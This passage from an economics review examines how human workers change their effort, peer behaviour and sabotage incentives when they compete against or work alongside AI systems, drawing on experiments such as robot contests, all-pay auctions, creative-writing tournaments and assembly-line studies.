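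They also looked for the effect in women's golf, which Annika Sörenstam dominated, and in men's and women's alpine skiing, which Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn dominated. None of the three had a reliable effect on highly ranked rivals. In men's downhill, the lowest-ranked skiers were 8 percentage points more likely to finish the course when Maier raced. This may be because downhill racers have practice runs, so weaker skiers can study the lines that better ones take.

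Golf is a poor guide to what would happen if an AI took the only bonus. The winner of a PGA Tour event receives 18% of the prize money and the runner-up 10.8%, and about half the field gets something. Even if Woods were certain to win, the others could still compete for most of the money. Alpine skiing is a closer comparison, because the winner takes about a third of the money and usually only the top ten receive any. But skiing also pays for second place, and athletes have reasons to do well besides prize money. Woods, Maier and the others were also beatable, unlike an AI that is 100 tickets ahead every month.

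### Programming contests

Programming contests are closer to office work. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) studied 2,775 programmers on TopCoder, a platform that runs coding competitions. Contestants had 75 minutes to solve three problems. TopCoder randomly assigned them to 755 virtual rooms of 15 to 20 people and gave cash prizes to the top two in each. Everyone could see the others' names, color-coded by skill rating.

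Chance determined the number of people in each room, so the researchers could measure how additional rivals affected performance. Increasing the number of contestants from 17 to 19 made little difference to the weakest programmers and lowered the scores of those in the middle. It raised the scores of the very best, but more than 95% of the observations came from programmers below the skill level at which the effect turned positive.

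This pattern fits a model in which each person knows their own ability but not their rivals'. A weak programmer has almost no chance of a prize with or without the extra rivals. For someone in the middle, each additional rival is likely to be a close competitor, so trying for a prize is less worth the effort. The best programmers can expect to win a prize, so they work a little harder to avoid losing it to the extra rivals. However, the study varied only the number of rivals, by adding two randomly chosen programmers, so the pattern may not hold when the added rival is one AI that beats nearly everyone.

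*Motives, Gender, and Experience* (Heite, Hoisl and Widmann, 2025) directly examines the effect of stronger opponents on the same platform, TopCoder, which splits contestants into two divisions at a fixed skill rating. The study compares programmers just above and just below that rating, who have nearly the same ability but face very different opponents. Among 1,677 programmers in 38 matches, performance was 20% lower on average against higher-ability opponents. Women and more experienced contestants responded more strongly than men and newcomers.

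This is better evidence of discouragement than the golf results, because it compares people of similar skill and the fall is large. But it comes from short contests that people chose to enter. A support agent who ranks below an AI every month has more time to become discouraged, but also has a salary, a manager and other reasons to keep working.

### Online workers facing a recorded score

*How (not) to Incent Crowd Workers* (Straub, Gimpel and colleagues, 2015) is the closest human experiment to a contest with a fixed-output AI. Its three studies recruited 874 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to move as many on-screen sliders as possible to their midpoint. In the contests, each person competed for a $1 bonus against the recorded results of one earlier participant. The instructions explained this, so everyone knew that the opponent could not respond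 to them. Participants could quit at any time by pressing a button.

Only the second study, with 331 people, varied the opponent's strength. One group could not see the opponent's score during the three-minute contest. The other three groups each saw the running score of a weak opponent (who finished 27 sliders), a middling one (47) or a strong one (66). The odds of completing the task were about 76% lower for people who saw the middling opponent's score than for people who saw no score, and 83% lower for those who saw the strong opponent's. People who saw the weak opponent's score were about as likely to finish as those who saw no score, but they completed roughly two fewer sliders.

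Both reactions fit the model, since people stopped when far behind and relaxed when far ahead. But discouragement mainly led people to quit. Those who kept going against the strong opponent did about as well as people who saw no score. With quitters included, average output against the strong opponent was 1.7 sliders lower, which could be due to chance. An employer that looked only at average output could therefore miss that some people had given up.

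The third study, with 394 people, had a less expected result. Some participants faced an opponent who worked at the speed they had reached in a practice round, so the contest should have been close. They completed 2.6 fewer sliders than people who saw no score, partly because more of them quit. Straub and colleagues suggest that the running score may have distracted or pressured them. The result doesn't clearly contradict the model, because people who can't see a score may already believe they have an even chance. Still, it doesn't support the idea that showing people an evenly matched rival makes them work harder.

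The stakes were small, the task was meaningless, and anyone who quit could move on to other paid work. Ana can't leave after ninety seconds, but she can turn to parts of her job that the ranking doesn't count, or do the minimum while she looks for another job. Hiding the AI's score might delay this, though probably not for long if she learns each month that the AI has won. Experiments in which people compete with machines for money test more directly whether they respond to an AI as they do to a strong human.

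## What do people do when they compete with machines for money?

In the best-known experiments, people who competed with a machine for money either tried slightly less hard when the machine was faster or did not react. None found anything like the collapse in effort that the tournament model predicts against an unbeatable rival. But none copied a tournament exactly, and in one of them people competed by spending money rather than by working.

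### Racing a robot

In *Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots*, Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues (2019) had 60 people, nearly all students, compete one at a time against a robot arm at a dull task. The person and the robot each received strings of 20 letters, counted the Gs and put a block in the bin for that number. Each correct answer earned a point. Participants played ten two-minute rounds for prizes of between 10 cents and $3.80, and they could stop a round early. The researchers randomly varied the robot's speed, so its score for a round ranged from 5 to 45 points. Participants could see its projected score.

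The higher score did not automatically win. A lottery decided each prize, with these odds:

chance of winning = (person's score − robot's score + 50) ÷ 100

Someone who scored 20 had a 65% chance of winning against the slowest robot and a 25% chance against the fastest. Against either robot, one more correct answer would have raised that chance by exactly one percentage point. In a tournament, the gain from extra effort depends on the rival's strength. Here it did not, so a person who cared only about earning money and avoiding effort would ignore the robot's speed.

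As the robot's score rose from 5 to 45, participants' scores fell by an average of 1.7 points, or 8.4%. The effect is statistically clear but small, given that the fastest robot was nine times as fast as the slowest.

However, the prize had no clear effect either. Raising it from 10 cents to $3.80 went with an increase of only 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. Kshirsagar and colleagues suggest that people may have paid more attention to their odds than to the money, because every five seconds a robotic voice announced their chance of winning. There is also a limit to how much faster anyone can count letters for two minutes. If a prize 38 times as large barely changes effort, the task is unlikely to show a large response to a rival. Ana has much more room to vary her effort over a month.

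Some participants may have misunderstood the lottery. One reported working less against a fast robot because "my efforts would have less gain", although every point added the same one percentage point to the chance of winning. Another tried hardest when the chance of winning was lowest.

### The loss-aversion account

Kshirsagar and colleagues took their design from a 2012 experiment by the economists David Gill and Victoria Prowse, in which both contestants were human. Gill and Prowse attributed discouragement to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. In their account, people compare what they get with what they expected. A better rival lowers the prize a person expects, so losing disappoints them less and they have less reason to work to avoid it.

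In symbols, let p be the chance of winning, v the prize and C the cost of effort. The number λ (lambda) measures how much more a loss hurts than an equal gain pleases. The person then maximizes:

p × v − C − (λ − 1) × p × (1 − p) × v

The first two terms are the expected prize and the cost of effort. The last is the expected disappointment minus the expected pleasure of winning. It is largest when the chance of winning is 50%, because the result is then most uncertain. Working harder therefore reduces this term for someone with a 65% chance, whose odds move further from 50%, but increases it for someone with a 25% chance, whose hopes rise even though they will still probably lose.

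Suppose the prize is $2 and a loss hurts 1.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases. Without loss aversion, an extra percentage point in the chance of winning is always worth 2 cents. With loss aversion, it is worth 2.3 cents when the chance is 65% and 1.5 cents when the chance is 25%. A faster robot lowers the chance of winning, so a correct answer is worth less to a loss-averse person even if it adds just as many percentage points.

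On this account, a strong rival should also discourage people more when the prize is larger, because losing it would be more disappointing. Gill and Prowse found this pattern. Kshirsagar and colleagues did not, and their results fit the account only if people cared about winning each round regardless of the prize.

A larger study casts more doubt on it. Gächter, Huang and Sefton (2018), in *Disappointment Aversion and Social Comparisons in a Real-Effort Competition*, repeated Gill and Prowse's experiment with 540 people in three waves. In each round, participants learned the score they were competing against, then positioned sliders on a screen. Some knew that this score came from another person in the session, while others saw only a "given number". The odds formula was the same as in the robot experiment.

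The two groups behaved almost identically, and neither showed the discouragement that Gill and Prowse had found. Each wave had one group of each kind, making six in total, and the rival's score had an effect that was at least marginally significant in only one of them. This is evidence against the idea that people work harder just because their rival is human. But prizes also had little effect on these participants, and seeing a number on a screen is different from working across the table from a robot.

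### When the robot's success raises pay

Dreyfuss, Heffetz and colleagues (2023), in *Additive vs. Subtractive Earning in Shared Human-Robot Work Environments*, tested the loss-aversion account in another way. They recruited 60 more students for almost the same task but changed one sign in the formula:

chance of winning = (person's score + robot's score) ÷ 100

A fast robot now raised the person's chance of winning. Each correct answer by the person still added one percentage point to that chance, so ordinary economic theory again predicts that the robot's speed will have no effect. Loss aversion predicts that a faster robot will encourage people, because they expect to win and have more to lose.

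In the new scheme, the discouragement disappeared and may have reversed. Each extra point for the robot was associated with a fall of 0.043 in the person's score in the original contest and a rise of 0.023 in the new scheme. The rise could be due to chance, but the difference between the two effects is unlikely to be (p = 0.004). Participants' comments were consistent with this, since in both schemes more people described working harder when the robot improved their odds than described the opposite.

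Because the robot looked the same in both schemes, the comparison makes it less likely that a fast machine simply intimidates people or sets a pace they try to match. Dreyfuss and colleagues argue that the comparison also counts against a simpler explanation, that people treat the robot's score as a target and give up when it is too high. That argument holds only if the effect truly reversed in the new scheme. If the real effect there is zero, people may simply have stopped treating the robot's score as a target once its points helped them.

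The two experiments also took place about eight months apart, and participants were not randomly assigned between them. Participants in the first received $10 for turning up, while those in the second received course credit. These differences probably matter little for the effect of the robot's speed, because each person faced robots of many speeds, but they make it harder to compare average scores and ratings across the experiments.

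### Ratings of the robot and of oneself

After each round, participants rated the robot's competence, how much they liked it and their own ability at the task. The table shows the average change in each rating when the robot's score rises from 5 to 45, calculated from Dreyfuss and colleagues' estimates.

| Measure | Robot's points lower the person's odds | Robot's points raise the person's odds |
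|---|---|---|
| Person's score in the task | −1.7 | +0.9 (could be chance) |
| Robot's competence (1 to 5) | +1.5 | +1.9 |
| Liking for the robot (1 to 5) | −0.6 | +1.2 |
| Own competence (1 to 7) | −0.9 | −0.3 |

People recognized a fast robot as competent under both schemes, but they liked it only when it improved their odds. It also made them less confident in their own ability under both schemes, and the drop was about three times as large when they were competing. This drop remained after the researchers controlled for people's own scores, so worse performance does not fully explain it. The task never changed, and the robot's speed was no evidence of how well a person could count letters.

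An employer that adds an AI rival might therefore see almost no change in output, even as its staff become less confident and come to dislike the system. The experiment lasted less than an hour, so it can't show whether lower confidence eventually reduces effort.

Comparison with AI does not always lower people's confidence. *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, an article in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, reports that people became more confident in their own creative abilities after seeing creative work they believed came from AI than after seeing work they believed came from a human peer. The results may differ because the robot's lead was a number on the screen, while people can decide for themselves how good a story or an idea is.

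People can also perform better after losing to a machine. Spatola and Normand (2020), in *Human vs. machine*, led participants to believe that an artificial agent had done better or worse than them on a test of mental control or intelligence. Those who believed it had done better then improved their performance, provided they did not feel uncomfortable with the agent or threatened by it. Participants in these studies were compared with a machine but did not compete with it for a prize.

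### Bidding against people and machines

Ana's reaction to an AI rival could depend on how it performs or on what her employer tells her about it. *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,395 people in the UK that separated these two influences.

Participants bid against a single opponent in 30 rounds of a live all-pay auction for a prize of 100 points. Each bid had to beat the current highest by 5 points. When a round ended, both players paid their own final bid, but only the higher bidder received the prize.

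The rules can trap people into bidding more than the prize is worth. Suppose a player has bid 95 and the opponent has bid 100. Giving up would lose the player 95 points, while winning with a bid of 105 would lose only 5 overall, so it is tempting to continue. The opponent then faces the same choice. The typical pair's closing price averaged 50 points, but in 14% of pairs the average was above 100.

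Participants faced either another person or one of two AI systems that had learned from 206 earlier pairs of human players. The first system imitated typical human bidding. The second gave more weight to decisions that had led to better results, and the instructions described it as "trained to play optimally". Participants read a true description of their opponent, which said that it was of a particular type, that it was equally likely to be either of two types, or only that it was "an opponent".

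People with the same kind of opponent read different descriptions, so Ferraz and Houf could estimate the effect of each description separately from the effect of the opponent. They measured these effects on the median price across pairs. The baseline was 56 points, for people who faced a human and had read nothing about their opponent's type.

| What changed | Effect on median price, as % of the prize | 95% margin of error |
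|---|---|---|
| Reading that the opponent was or might be human | +6.7 | +1.0 to +12.3 |
| Reading that it was or might be an AI trained to play optimally | −8.8 | −15.8 to −1.8 |
| Reading that it was or might be an AI trained to imitate humans | +0.3 | Includes zero |
| Reading that it was or might be "an AI" | −3.2 | Includes zero |
| Facing the imitating AI | −9.3 | −17.0 to −1.7 |
| Facing the optimizing AI | −9.3 | −15.6 to −3.0 |

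Prices differed by about 15% of the prize depending on whether the opponent was described as a human or an optimizing machine, even though the actual opponent was the same. Describing the opponent simply as "AI" had no detectable effect. This suggests that people were responding to what the description implied about the contest, not simply to whether the opponent was a machine.

The descriptions changed how often players raised their bids when they were already ahead, but not how often they responded after falling behind. Ferraz and Houf suggest that a possible human rival may bring out a desire to win, while pushing ahead against an optimizing machine may seem futile, though they could not test this directly. After 30 rounds, 61% of the people who had read that their opponent was definitely human guessed that it had been an AI, so the human description does not seem to have worked by convincing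 everyone. They may still have believed it while they were bidding.

Prices were lower against the AI systems, but most of the reduction seems to have come from how the systems bid. Participants' own contributions to the price hardly changed, so the lower prices do not show that people gave up. People responded less often and raised their own leading bids more often. The systems never stopped bidding when they were only one step behind, so people could win a round against them only by raising again while ahead.

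Both players finished with positive earnings in 14.9% of human pairs but in only 5.1% of pairs with an AI. Two people sometimes settled into taking turns to win at low prices, which the AI systems seldom did. The AI systems had few examples of this cooperation to copy, because both players had positive earnings in only 28 of the 206 pairs they learned from. The result applies to these two systems, and an AI designed to cooperate might do better.

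Ferraz and Houf assigned the descriptions to whole sessions, so differences between sessions could explain part of the effects. For example, the session in which everyone read that they faced a human ran first and supplied the training data. The stakes were also low. The 100-point prize was worth 20 pence, and participants who finished with a negative total lost only their bonus, so someone far below zero could keep bidding at almost no cost.

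### Why bidding is not the same as working

In both the auction and a tournament, losers as well as winners give up what they put in. If Ana works late all month and finishes fifth, she doesn't get those evenings back. But her extra effort also resolves tickets, while a higher bid in the auction produces nothing and reduces what the players take home.

Whether it is good for people to compete less depends on the setting. In the auction, describing a rival as an optimizing machine led people to waste less money. If the same description made Ana resolve fewer tickets, her employer would lose output. The auction also measures how much people will spend to win, which may not show how hard they will work, because bidding again takes only a click while resolving more tickets takes time and concentration.

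This difference may help explain why studies of human rivals have conflicting results. Gächter and colleagues found no difference between competing with a person and competing with a number when people positioned sliders. But they describe an earlier experiment by Herrmann and Orzen in which people invested more money in a contest against another person than in one against a computer's random choice. The auction had a similar result. Perhaps people will pay a little extra to beat another person but are less willing, or less able, to work faster to do so.

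Beating a person may also be more fun. Ito (2026), in *Game AI Not Fun?*, combined nine studies of games and found that players had less fun when competing with a computer, a medium-to-large difference. Enjoyment matters less when the contest is part of a job, but a sales contest that staff used to enjoy could lose some of its appeal if a bot is in the lead.

### Writing against chatbots

In the experiment closest to professional work, *Creative and Strategic Capabilities of Generative AI*, Bohren, Hakimov and Lalive (2024) asked people in the United States to write a short text describing a future society or something they would invent. Participants had up to ten minutes and received £2 for taking part. Other people then rated the texts for creativity from 0 to 10.

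Of the participants who wrote without AI help, 688 competed only with other people, and the most creative 10% earned a £5 bonus. Another 253 knew they were also competing with AI chatbots and earned the bonus only if their work ranked in the top 10% of all entries, including the chatbots'.

On average, competition from AI made no detectable difference to creativity. The estimated effect was a fall of 0.03 points, and a fall of more than about 0.14 is unlikely given the margin of error. People competing with AI spent longer on the task, 6.7 minutes compared with 6.0. This suggests they tried at least as hard, although they may have spent some of the extra time worrying about how to beat a chatbot.

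There is weak evidence that competing with AI discourages women more than men. Women's ratings were 0.15 points lower when they competed with AI, while men's did not change significantly. Bohren and colleagues had planned this comparison before they ran the experiment. However, the result weakened when they accounted for participants' backgrounds, and there was no significant effect for either group when five research assistants rated the same texts.

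Working with AI may affect people differently from competing against it. *Can AI Bridge the Gender Gap in Competitiveness?* (Mourelatos, Zervas and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment in which AI assistance removed an 11-percentage-point gap between men and women in choosing to compete. This result is about whether people enter a contest, not how well they perform in it.

The writers would have had good reason to be discouraged if they had known how strong the AI was. ChatGPT-4 produced 57% of the texts in the top 10%. Only 11 of the 253 people who knew they were competing with AI reached that group, so their chance of a bonus was about 4% rather than 10%. In a tournament model with many equally able writers and normally distributed luck, that drop would cut effort by almost half.

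The instructions did not tell participants how good the chatbots were or how many entries they would submit. The researchers collected the AI texts in May 2023, when many participants may not have expected a chatbot to write creatively. A worker who sees an AI at the top of the leaderboard every month has much clearer information about the competition. The participants also submitted only one text each, so they had no chance to learn from losing.

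People also paid little attention to AI rivals in a strategy game. In *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026), more than 200 people entered tournaments in which each player divided 100 campaign trips among nine states and won a state by sending more trips there than the opponent. The first tournament was for people only, the second added several language models, and the third had equal numbers of human and AI entries. Participants could submit a different strategy to each tournament, but they hardly changed their choices. The prizes were signed books and a lunch with a researcher, and the game measured strategy rather than effort. People took the top ten places in every tournament, so the AI entrants were not strong enough to make anyone give up.

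### Comparison with the tournament model

In the tournament model, Ana's effort depends on her rival's strength, not on whether the rival is an AI or a person. Several findings fit this. People worked equally hard against a human's score and a bare number. Calling a rival simply "AI" did not detectably change how people bid, and they chose almost the same strategies when language models joined the game. An AI "trained to play optimally" sounds hard to beat, so the lower bids against it also fit the model if people doubted that bidding more would help.

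The basic model predicts no discouragement in the robot experiment, because each correct answer improved people's odds by the same amount whatever the robot's speed, but people were slightly discouraged. Loss aversion or confusion about the lottery could explain this. The model also cannot easily explain why people bid more when their opponent might be human, unless they expected a closer contest or valued beating a person for its own sake.

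The experiments provide less evidence about the model's most important prediction, that effort collapses when a rival is almost unbeatable. The robot lottery paid the same for each extra point whatever the robot's speed, and the writers did not know how strong the AI was. In Straub and colleagues' slider contests, by contrast, the higher score won the whole bonus, and many people quit when they saw a strong human opponent's score. The difference between those results and the robot's 8% effect may come from how the prize was awarded rather than from whether the rival was human.

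If so, an employer could weaken the discouragement effect by making each ticket raise the chance of a bonus by the same amount, however far ahead the AI is. Ana would then have a reason to resolve one more ticket even when she had no hope of catching the AI. The robot experiment suggests that some discouragement would remain, but the experiment lasted only ten short rounds, and its prizes were worth less than $4.

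## Do people still push each other when some coworkers are machines?

Coworkers can change how hard a person works even when they don't affect that person's pay. Economists call this a peer effect. If AI systems replace some of Ana's coworkers, she might slow down even if her bonus formula and tickets stay the same.

Peer effects can arise in several ways. Ana may work faster because a colleague can see her, or because she would be ashamed to fall behind even if nobody noticed. She may also work faster because she cares about the colleagues who have to deal with the tickets she leaves, or envies those who earn more than she does. And she may learn from them, for example by overhearing how someone calms an angry customer. An AI system can also teach her, but it does not judge her for slacking, suffer from her backlog or earn a bonus she might envy.

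### Envelopes, checkouts and golf courses

Falk and Ichino (2006), in *Clean Evidence on Peer Effects*, paid people a fixed amount to put letters into envelopes, so working faster earned them nothing extra. Some worked alone and others shared a room with one other person. Those in pairs produced more on average, and output was more alike between two people in the same room than between people in different rooms. When a partner's output was 10% higher, a person's own output was about 1.4% higher. The least productive people responded most.

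Mas and Moretti (2006), in *Peers at Work*, found an effect of similar size among supermarket cashiers. The study covered 394 cashiers in six stores, according to Wilson Quarterly's *Speedy Spillovers* (2009). Mas and Moretti used scanner records to measure how many items each cashier scanned per second and how that speed changed between ten-minute periods as colleagues started and finished their shifts. When the usual speed of the others on duty rose by 10%, a cashier worked 1.7% faster. For Ana, a 1.7% increase would be about seven extra tickets a month.

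The cashiers had good reason to slow down when a fast colleague was working, because their pay hardly depended on their own output and the colleague shortened the lines for everyone. They sped up instead, and the layout of the stores helps explain why. In the version published in 2009, Mas and Moretti report that cashiers responded to the productivity of coworkers who could see them, but not of those who couldn't. If fast colleagues simply inspired people, being seen by them should not have mattered. The effect was also stronger between cashiers who often worked together, presumably because they cared more about each other's opinion. Slow cashiers sped up most, while fast ones did not slow down much beside slow colleagues.

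Professional golfers showed no such effect. In *Peer Effects in the Workplace*, Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo (2009) studied the first two rounds of PGA Tour tournaments, when the Tour randomly groups players of similar standing. A golfer whose partners were one stroke better improved by at most 0.043 strokes, and probably not at all. In an earlier version, Guryan and colleagues suggested that large prizes may lead people to ignore social influences, that people who are easily influenced may never reach the top of the sport, or that golfers may learn to shut their partners out. Effort may also affect golf scores less than it affects scanning speed.

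Across 34 laboratory and field studies available by 2015, a 10% rise in coworkers' productivity raised a worker's own by an average of 1.2%. The average was similar in laboratories and real workplaces, but the effect varied so much between settings that it was probably zero or negative in about a fifth of them. It was larger where pay depended on the group's output. Where workers competed for something they needed to do their jobs, the effect was reduced by enough to cancel the average. This suggests that peer effects may be weak in ranked teams, though the evidence comes from only four groups of workers.

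### A robot on the assembly line

Corgnet, Hernán-Gonzalez and Mateo (2019), in *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, tested what happens when a machine replaces a coworker. They had 192 people work in three-person lines, copying colored patterns onto a grid. The first worker had 12 seconds to fill in the blue cells, then the second filled in another color and the third filled in the last. Each correct cell earned one cent and each wrong cell lost one. Participants worked for five periods of five minutes, with new teammates and a new place in the line each time.

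For half of the participants, a computer program that the researchers called a robot took one of the three places in the line. It completed as many cells and made as many mistakes as the average person. Participants knew which place it had. Some participants earned a piece rate for their own cells, while others received a third of what the line earned.

People in lines with a robot produced 8.3 cents less per period, which is roughly 2% of the maximum of about 368 cents. The effect may be larger in other jobs, because most of these people were already close to the maximum and could not have worked much faster.

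*Peer effects in an automated world* (Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo, 2023) concludes that people who work with algorithms underperform those who work with people, especially under team incentives. The 2019 results offer little evidence that the loss is larger under team incentives. It was 9.6 cents under team pay and 7.5 cents under the piece rate, and the two-cent difference is well within the margin of error.

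### Pressure, concern and envy

The two pay schemes let the researchers separate concern for teammates from envy. Under team pay, a person who works harder raises everyone's earnings equally, so concern is a reason to work harder, but envy is not, because nobody can get ahead. Under the piece rate, working harder doesn't help teammates, but it does keep a person from earning less than them. Corgnet and colleagues assumed that people feel neither concern nor envy towards a robot, so a robot should mainly affect caring people under team pay and envious people under the piece rate.

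After the task, participants made four choices about dividing money with another person. Based on these choices, 44% were classed as altruistic because they usually chose whatever gave the other person more, and 37% were classed as envious because they avoided options that left them with less than the other person.

| Pay scheme | Participants | Change in output with a robot in the line, cents per period |
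|---|---|---|
| Team pay | Altruistic | −15.8 |
| Team pay | Not altruistic | −6.0 (could be chance) |
| Piece rate | Envious | −18.6 |
| Piece rate | Not envious | +0.2 (could be chance) |

The pattern matches the predictions, and the evidence is stronger for envy than for altruism. The estimate for people who were not altruistic is so imprecise that their true loss could be as large as the altruists'. Participants made the four choices after working with people or a robot, which might have influenced their answers.

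To measure social pressure, the researchers looked at people in the middle of a line that included a robot. Under team pay, these people produced 35 cents more per period when the next in line, who received their work, was a human rather than the robot. That difference is about 10% of the maximum, far more than the average effect of having a robot in the line. Under the piece rate, the difference was only 5 cents and could be due to chance. Human observers seem to have made people work harder only when the observers' pay depended on them.

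The 35 cents could partly reflect whose work the middle workers received, because those with a human behind them always had the robot in front, and those with the robot behind them always had a human in front. But the same was true under the piece rate, where the order made little difference.

Despite the paper's title, participants showed no sign of rage, and they rated their mood about the same with and without a robot. They seem to have been indifferent to the robot and to have lost a reason to work for, or keep up with, another person.

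### When an AI breaks the chain

In the grid experiment, the robot's effect came from people's feelings about one another. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that an AI can weaken discipline even among workers who care only about money.

In the model, workers complete a project one after another, and each can see whether the person just before them did their part. The employer sees only whether the project succeeds, and pays each worker a bonus if it does. One person's effort is worth more when the others also work, so a worker who sees that the previous one shirked has little reason to work, and the same is then true of the next worker. Cheng and colleagues call this a domino effect. Fear of setting it off motivates everyone to work, because one person's shirking would ruin the whole project.

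The smallest bonus that keeps a worker from shirking is:

bonus = cost of effort ÷ (chance of success if the worker works − chance if the worker shirks)

Suppose Ana and two colleagues handle a complicated refund in sequence, with Ana first. Working hard is as unpleasant for each of them as losing $100. The refund is sure to go through if all three work hard, and each person who shirks halves the chance. If Ana shirks, the other two follow, and the chance falls to 12.5%. To make hard work worthwhile for her, the bonus she gets if the refund goes through must be 100 ÷ (1 − 0.125), or about $114. If the last worker shirks, nobody follows and the chance falls only to 50%, so that worker needs a bonus of $200.

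An AI that always does its part keeps one worker's slacking from spreading to the others. In the next table, the AI costs the company $100, the same as a person's effort.

| Position of the AI | First place | Middle place | Last place | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $114 | $133 | $200 | $448 |
| First | AI, $100 | $133 | $200 | $433 |
| Middle | $200 | AI, $100 | $200 | $500 |
| Last | $133 | $200 | AI, $100 | $433 |

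With the AI in the middle, the last worker always receives finished work and carries on, whatever Ana does. If she shirks, the project's chance of success now falls only by half. If the company left her bonus at $114, she would gain $14 by working, after the cost of her effort, and an average of $57 by shirking. The company has to raise her bonus to $200 to get her to work, and the team ends up costing more than it did without the AI.

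Cheng and colleagues find that the employer of a three-person team should vary whether the AI takes the first or the last place, without telling workers which, and should never replace the middle worker. In the refund example, the best mix of the two placements lowers the average cost to $427, but that advantage disappears if workers can tell which coworker is a machine. The employer would do better still with an AI that stops work when the step before it hasn't been done. Placed last, such an AI would restore the domino effect and reduce the cost to $348, and it would never have to stop because everyone would work.

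These are predictions about what an employer would have to pay, and nobody has tested them in a workplace. They also depend on workers receiving a bonus for joint success. In a tournament, a colleague who shirks improves Ana's chances, so seeing an unfinished step would not lead to the same chain of reactions.

### Making ads with an AI partner

Output may not fall when social ties weaken, because an AI partner also does some of the work. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly paired 2,234 people with another person or an AI agent to create online ads for a think tank. The partners could chat, edit the text and choose or generate images. Participants had 40 minutes and earned a flat $9, with a chance of a $100 prize for producing many good ads.

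People with an AI partner produced about 5.8 ads each, 50% more than the 3.9 produced by people with a human partner. But human pairs had two workers, so each pair produced about 7.7 ads, a third more than one person with an AI. Raters preferred the text from the teams with AI and the images from the human pairs. When the researchers ran a sample of the ads on the social network X, ads from both kinds of team performed about equally well.

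The share of messages that were social or emotional was 18% lower with an AI partner than with a human one, while the share about the task was 25% higher. But people sent 62% more messages to an AI, so they probably sent more social messages too. Ju and Aral did not tell participants what kind of partner they had, but nearly 95% of those with an AI guessed correctly.

In human pairs, people who devoted more of their messages to social matters produced more ads. Among people with an AI partner, the share of social messages was almost unrelated to the number of ads they produced. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that friendly talk helps people work together and does little when they work with a machine.

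The experiment does not show that people tried harder with an AI. They made 62% fewer edits to the text and left 58% of the writing to their partner, compared with 50% in human pairs. The experiment also had no group that worked alone. An employer who saw only the number of ads could easily mistake the AI's contribution for extra human effort.

### Peer effects in a ranked team

Most of these people were not paid by rank, but the golfers were, and they showed no peer effect. If large prizes crowd out social motives, a ranked team would lose little peer-driven effort when AI replaced some of Ana's colleagues. If golfers are just unusual, the loss could be larger. Forced ranking in an office is probably more like the checkout than the golf course, since a yearly grade gives people little reason to hurry on a particular afternoon, and whether a colleague is watching might matter more.

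Ranking can also reverse the effect of caring about colleagues, because Ana's hard work helps them under team pay but may cost them a bonus in a tournament. In the tournament model, she and an equally able colleague competing for $2,000 each resolve about 32 tickets more than the minimum. If each values a dollar for the other as much as 10 cents for themselves, winning is worth only $1,800 because it costs the other person the prize, and both resolve about 29 extra tickets. If instead each is envious, and losing to the other hurts as much as losing another $400, they resolve about 38.

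Neither feeling applies to an AI. If Ana's rival were an equally good AI whose results varied as much as a person's, she would resolve 32 extra tickets whether she was considerate or envious. An AI rival would make a considerate worker try harder and an envious one try less hard. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, but the grid experiment supports the part about envy. It also fits the auction in which people bid more when they read that their rival was or might be human. The slider experiment counts against it, because people there worked equally hard against a person's score and a bare number.

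How much coworkers push each other also depends on whether the company adds an AI to the team or replaces people with it. If an AI joins the leaderboard as an eleventh contestant, Ana's nine colleagues can still see how she is doing, and she can still envy them. If it replaces six of them, she has only three left to impress or overtake. Among the cashiers and the envelope stuffers, the slowest workers responded most to their peers. The slowest workers also have the least chance of winning a prize in a tournament, so replacing most of a team with AI may remove the peer pressure that was their main reason to keep working.

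## Does an AI rival make sabotage more likely?

Ana can improve her rank by resolving more tickets or by making her rivals resolve fewer. Economists call the second approach sabotage, which includes any act, even refusing to help, that lowers a rival's output at some disadvantage to the saboteur. In theory and in experiments with human rivals, larger prizes encourage sabotage. Whether people would sabotage an AI depends mainly on how far ahead it is and how they feel about harming it. There is direct evidence only on the second factor.

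### Why sabotage leads to smaller prizes

Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, extended the tournament model to workers who can harm each other. A ticket that Ana takes away from her rival widens her lead as much as a ticket she resolves herself. She should therefore do both until the last unit of each costs her as much as it adds to her expected winnings:

marginal cost of effort = marginal cost of sabotage = prize spread × gain in the chance of winning

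Sabotage takes time, risks punishment and may cause guilt. A larger gap between the winner's and loser's pay gives workers more to gain from winning, so they put in more effort and sabotage more.

In the earlier example, two equally able people competing for $2,000 each resolved 32 tickets more than the minimum. Suppose they can also sabotage each other, and that destroying a given number of tickets is four times as burdensome as resolving that many extra. Each still resolves 32 extra tickets but now destroys 8 of the other's. The sabotage cancels out, so each wins half the time, and the company loses 16 tickets. Doubling the prize spread doubles both the extra tickets resolved and the tickets destroyed.

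This gives the company a reason to offer a smaller prize spread. Suppose an extra ticket is worth about $16 to the company. If sabotage were impossible, the best spread would be $2,000, and the company would gain $255 per worker after compensating workers for their effort. With sabotage, a $2,000 spread yields only $64 per worker. The best spread is then $1,200, which yields $115 per worker.

Lazear concluded that some compression of pay is efficient among workers who are compared with one another. But in *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey of the research, Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) point out that a smaller pay spread also reduces effort. They cite a 1991 proposal by Robert Drago and Geoffrey Turnbull to abandon tournaments where sabotage is a serious threat.

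The number of rivals also matters. If Ana has nine equally able rivals, taking a ticket from one of them helps her only a ninth as much as resolving one more herself, because it doesn't affect the other eight. Keeping a useful trick to herself is a better strategy because it puts all nine at a disadvantage.

### Less help, lower ratings

Withholding help is hard to observe, so *Incentives for Helping on the Job* (Drago and Garvey, 1998) relied on what Australian employees reported about their coworkers. The working-paper version (Drago and Garvey, 1993) describes a survey with 839 respondents at 23 workplaces. The survey measured helping by asking whether colleagues refused to let others use their tools, equipment or machinery. More than half of the respondents in the main analysis said this never happened.

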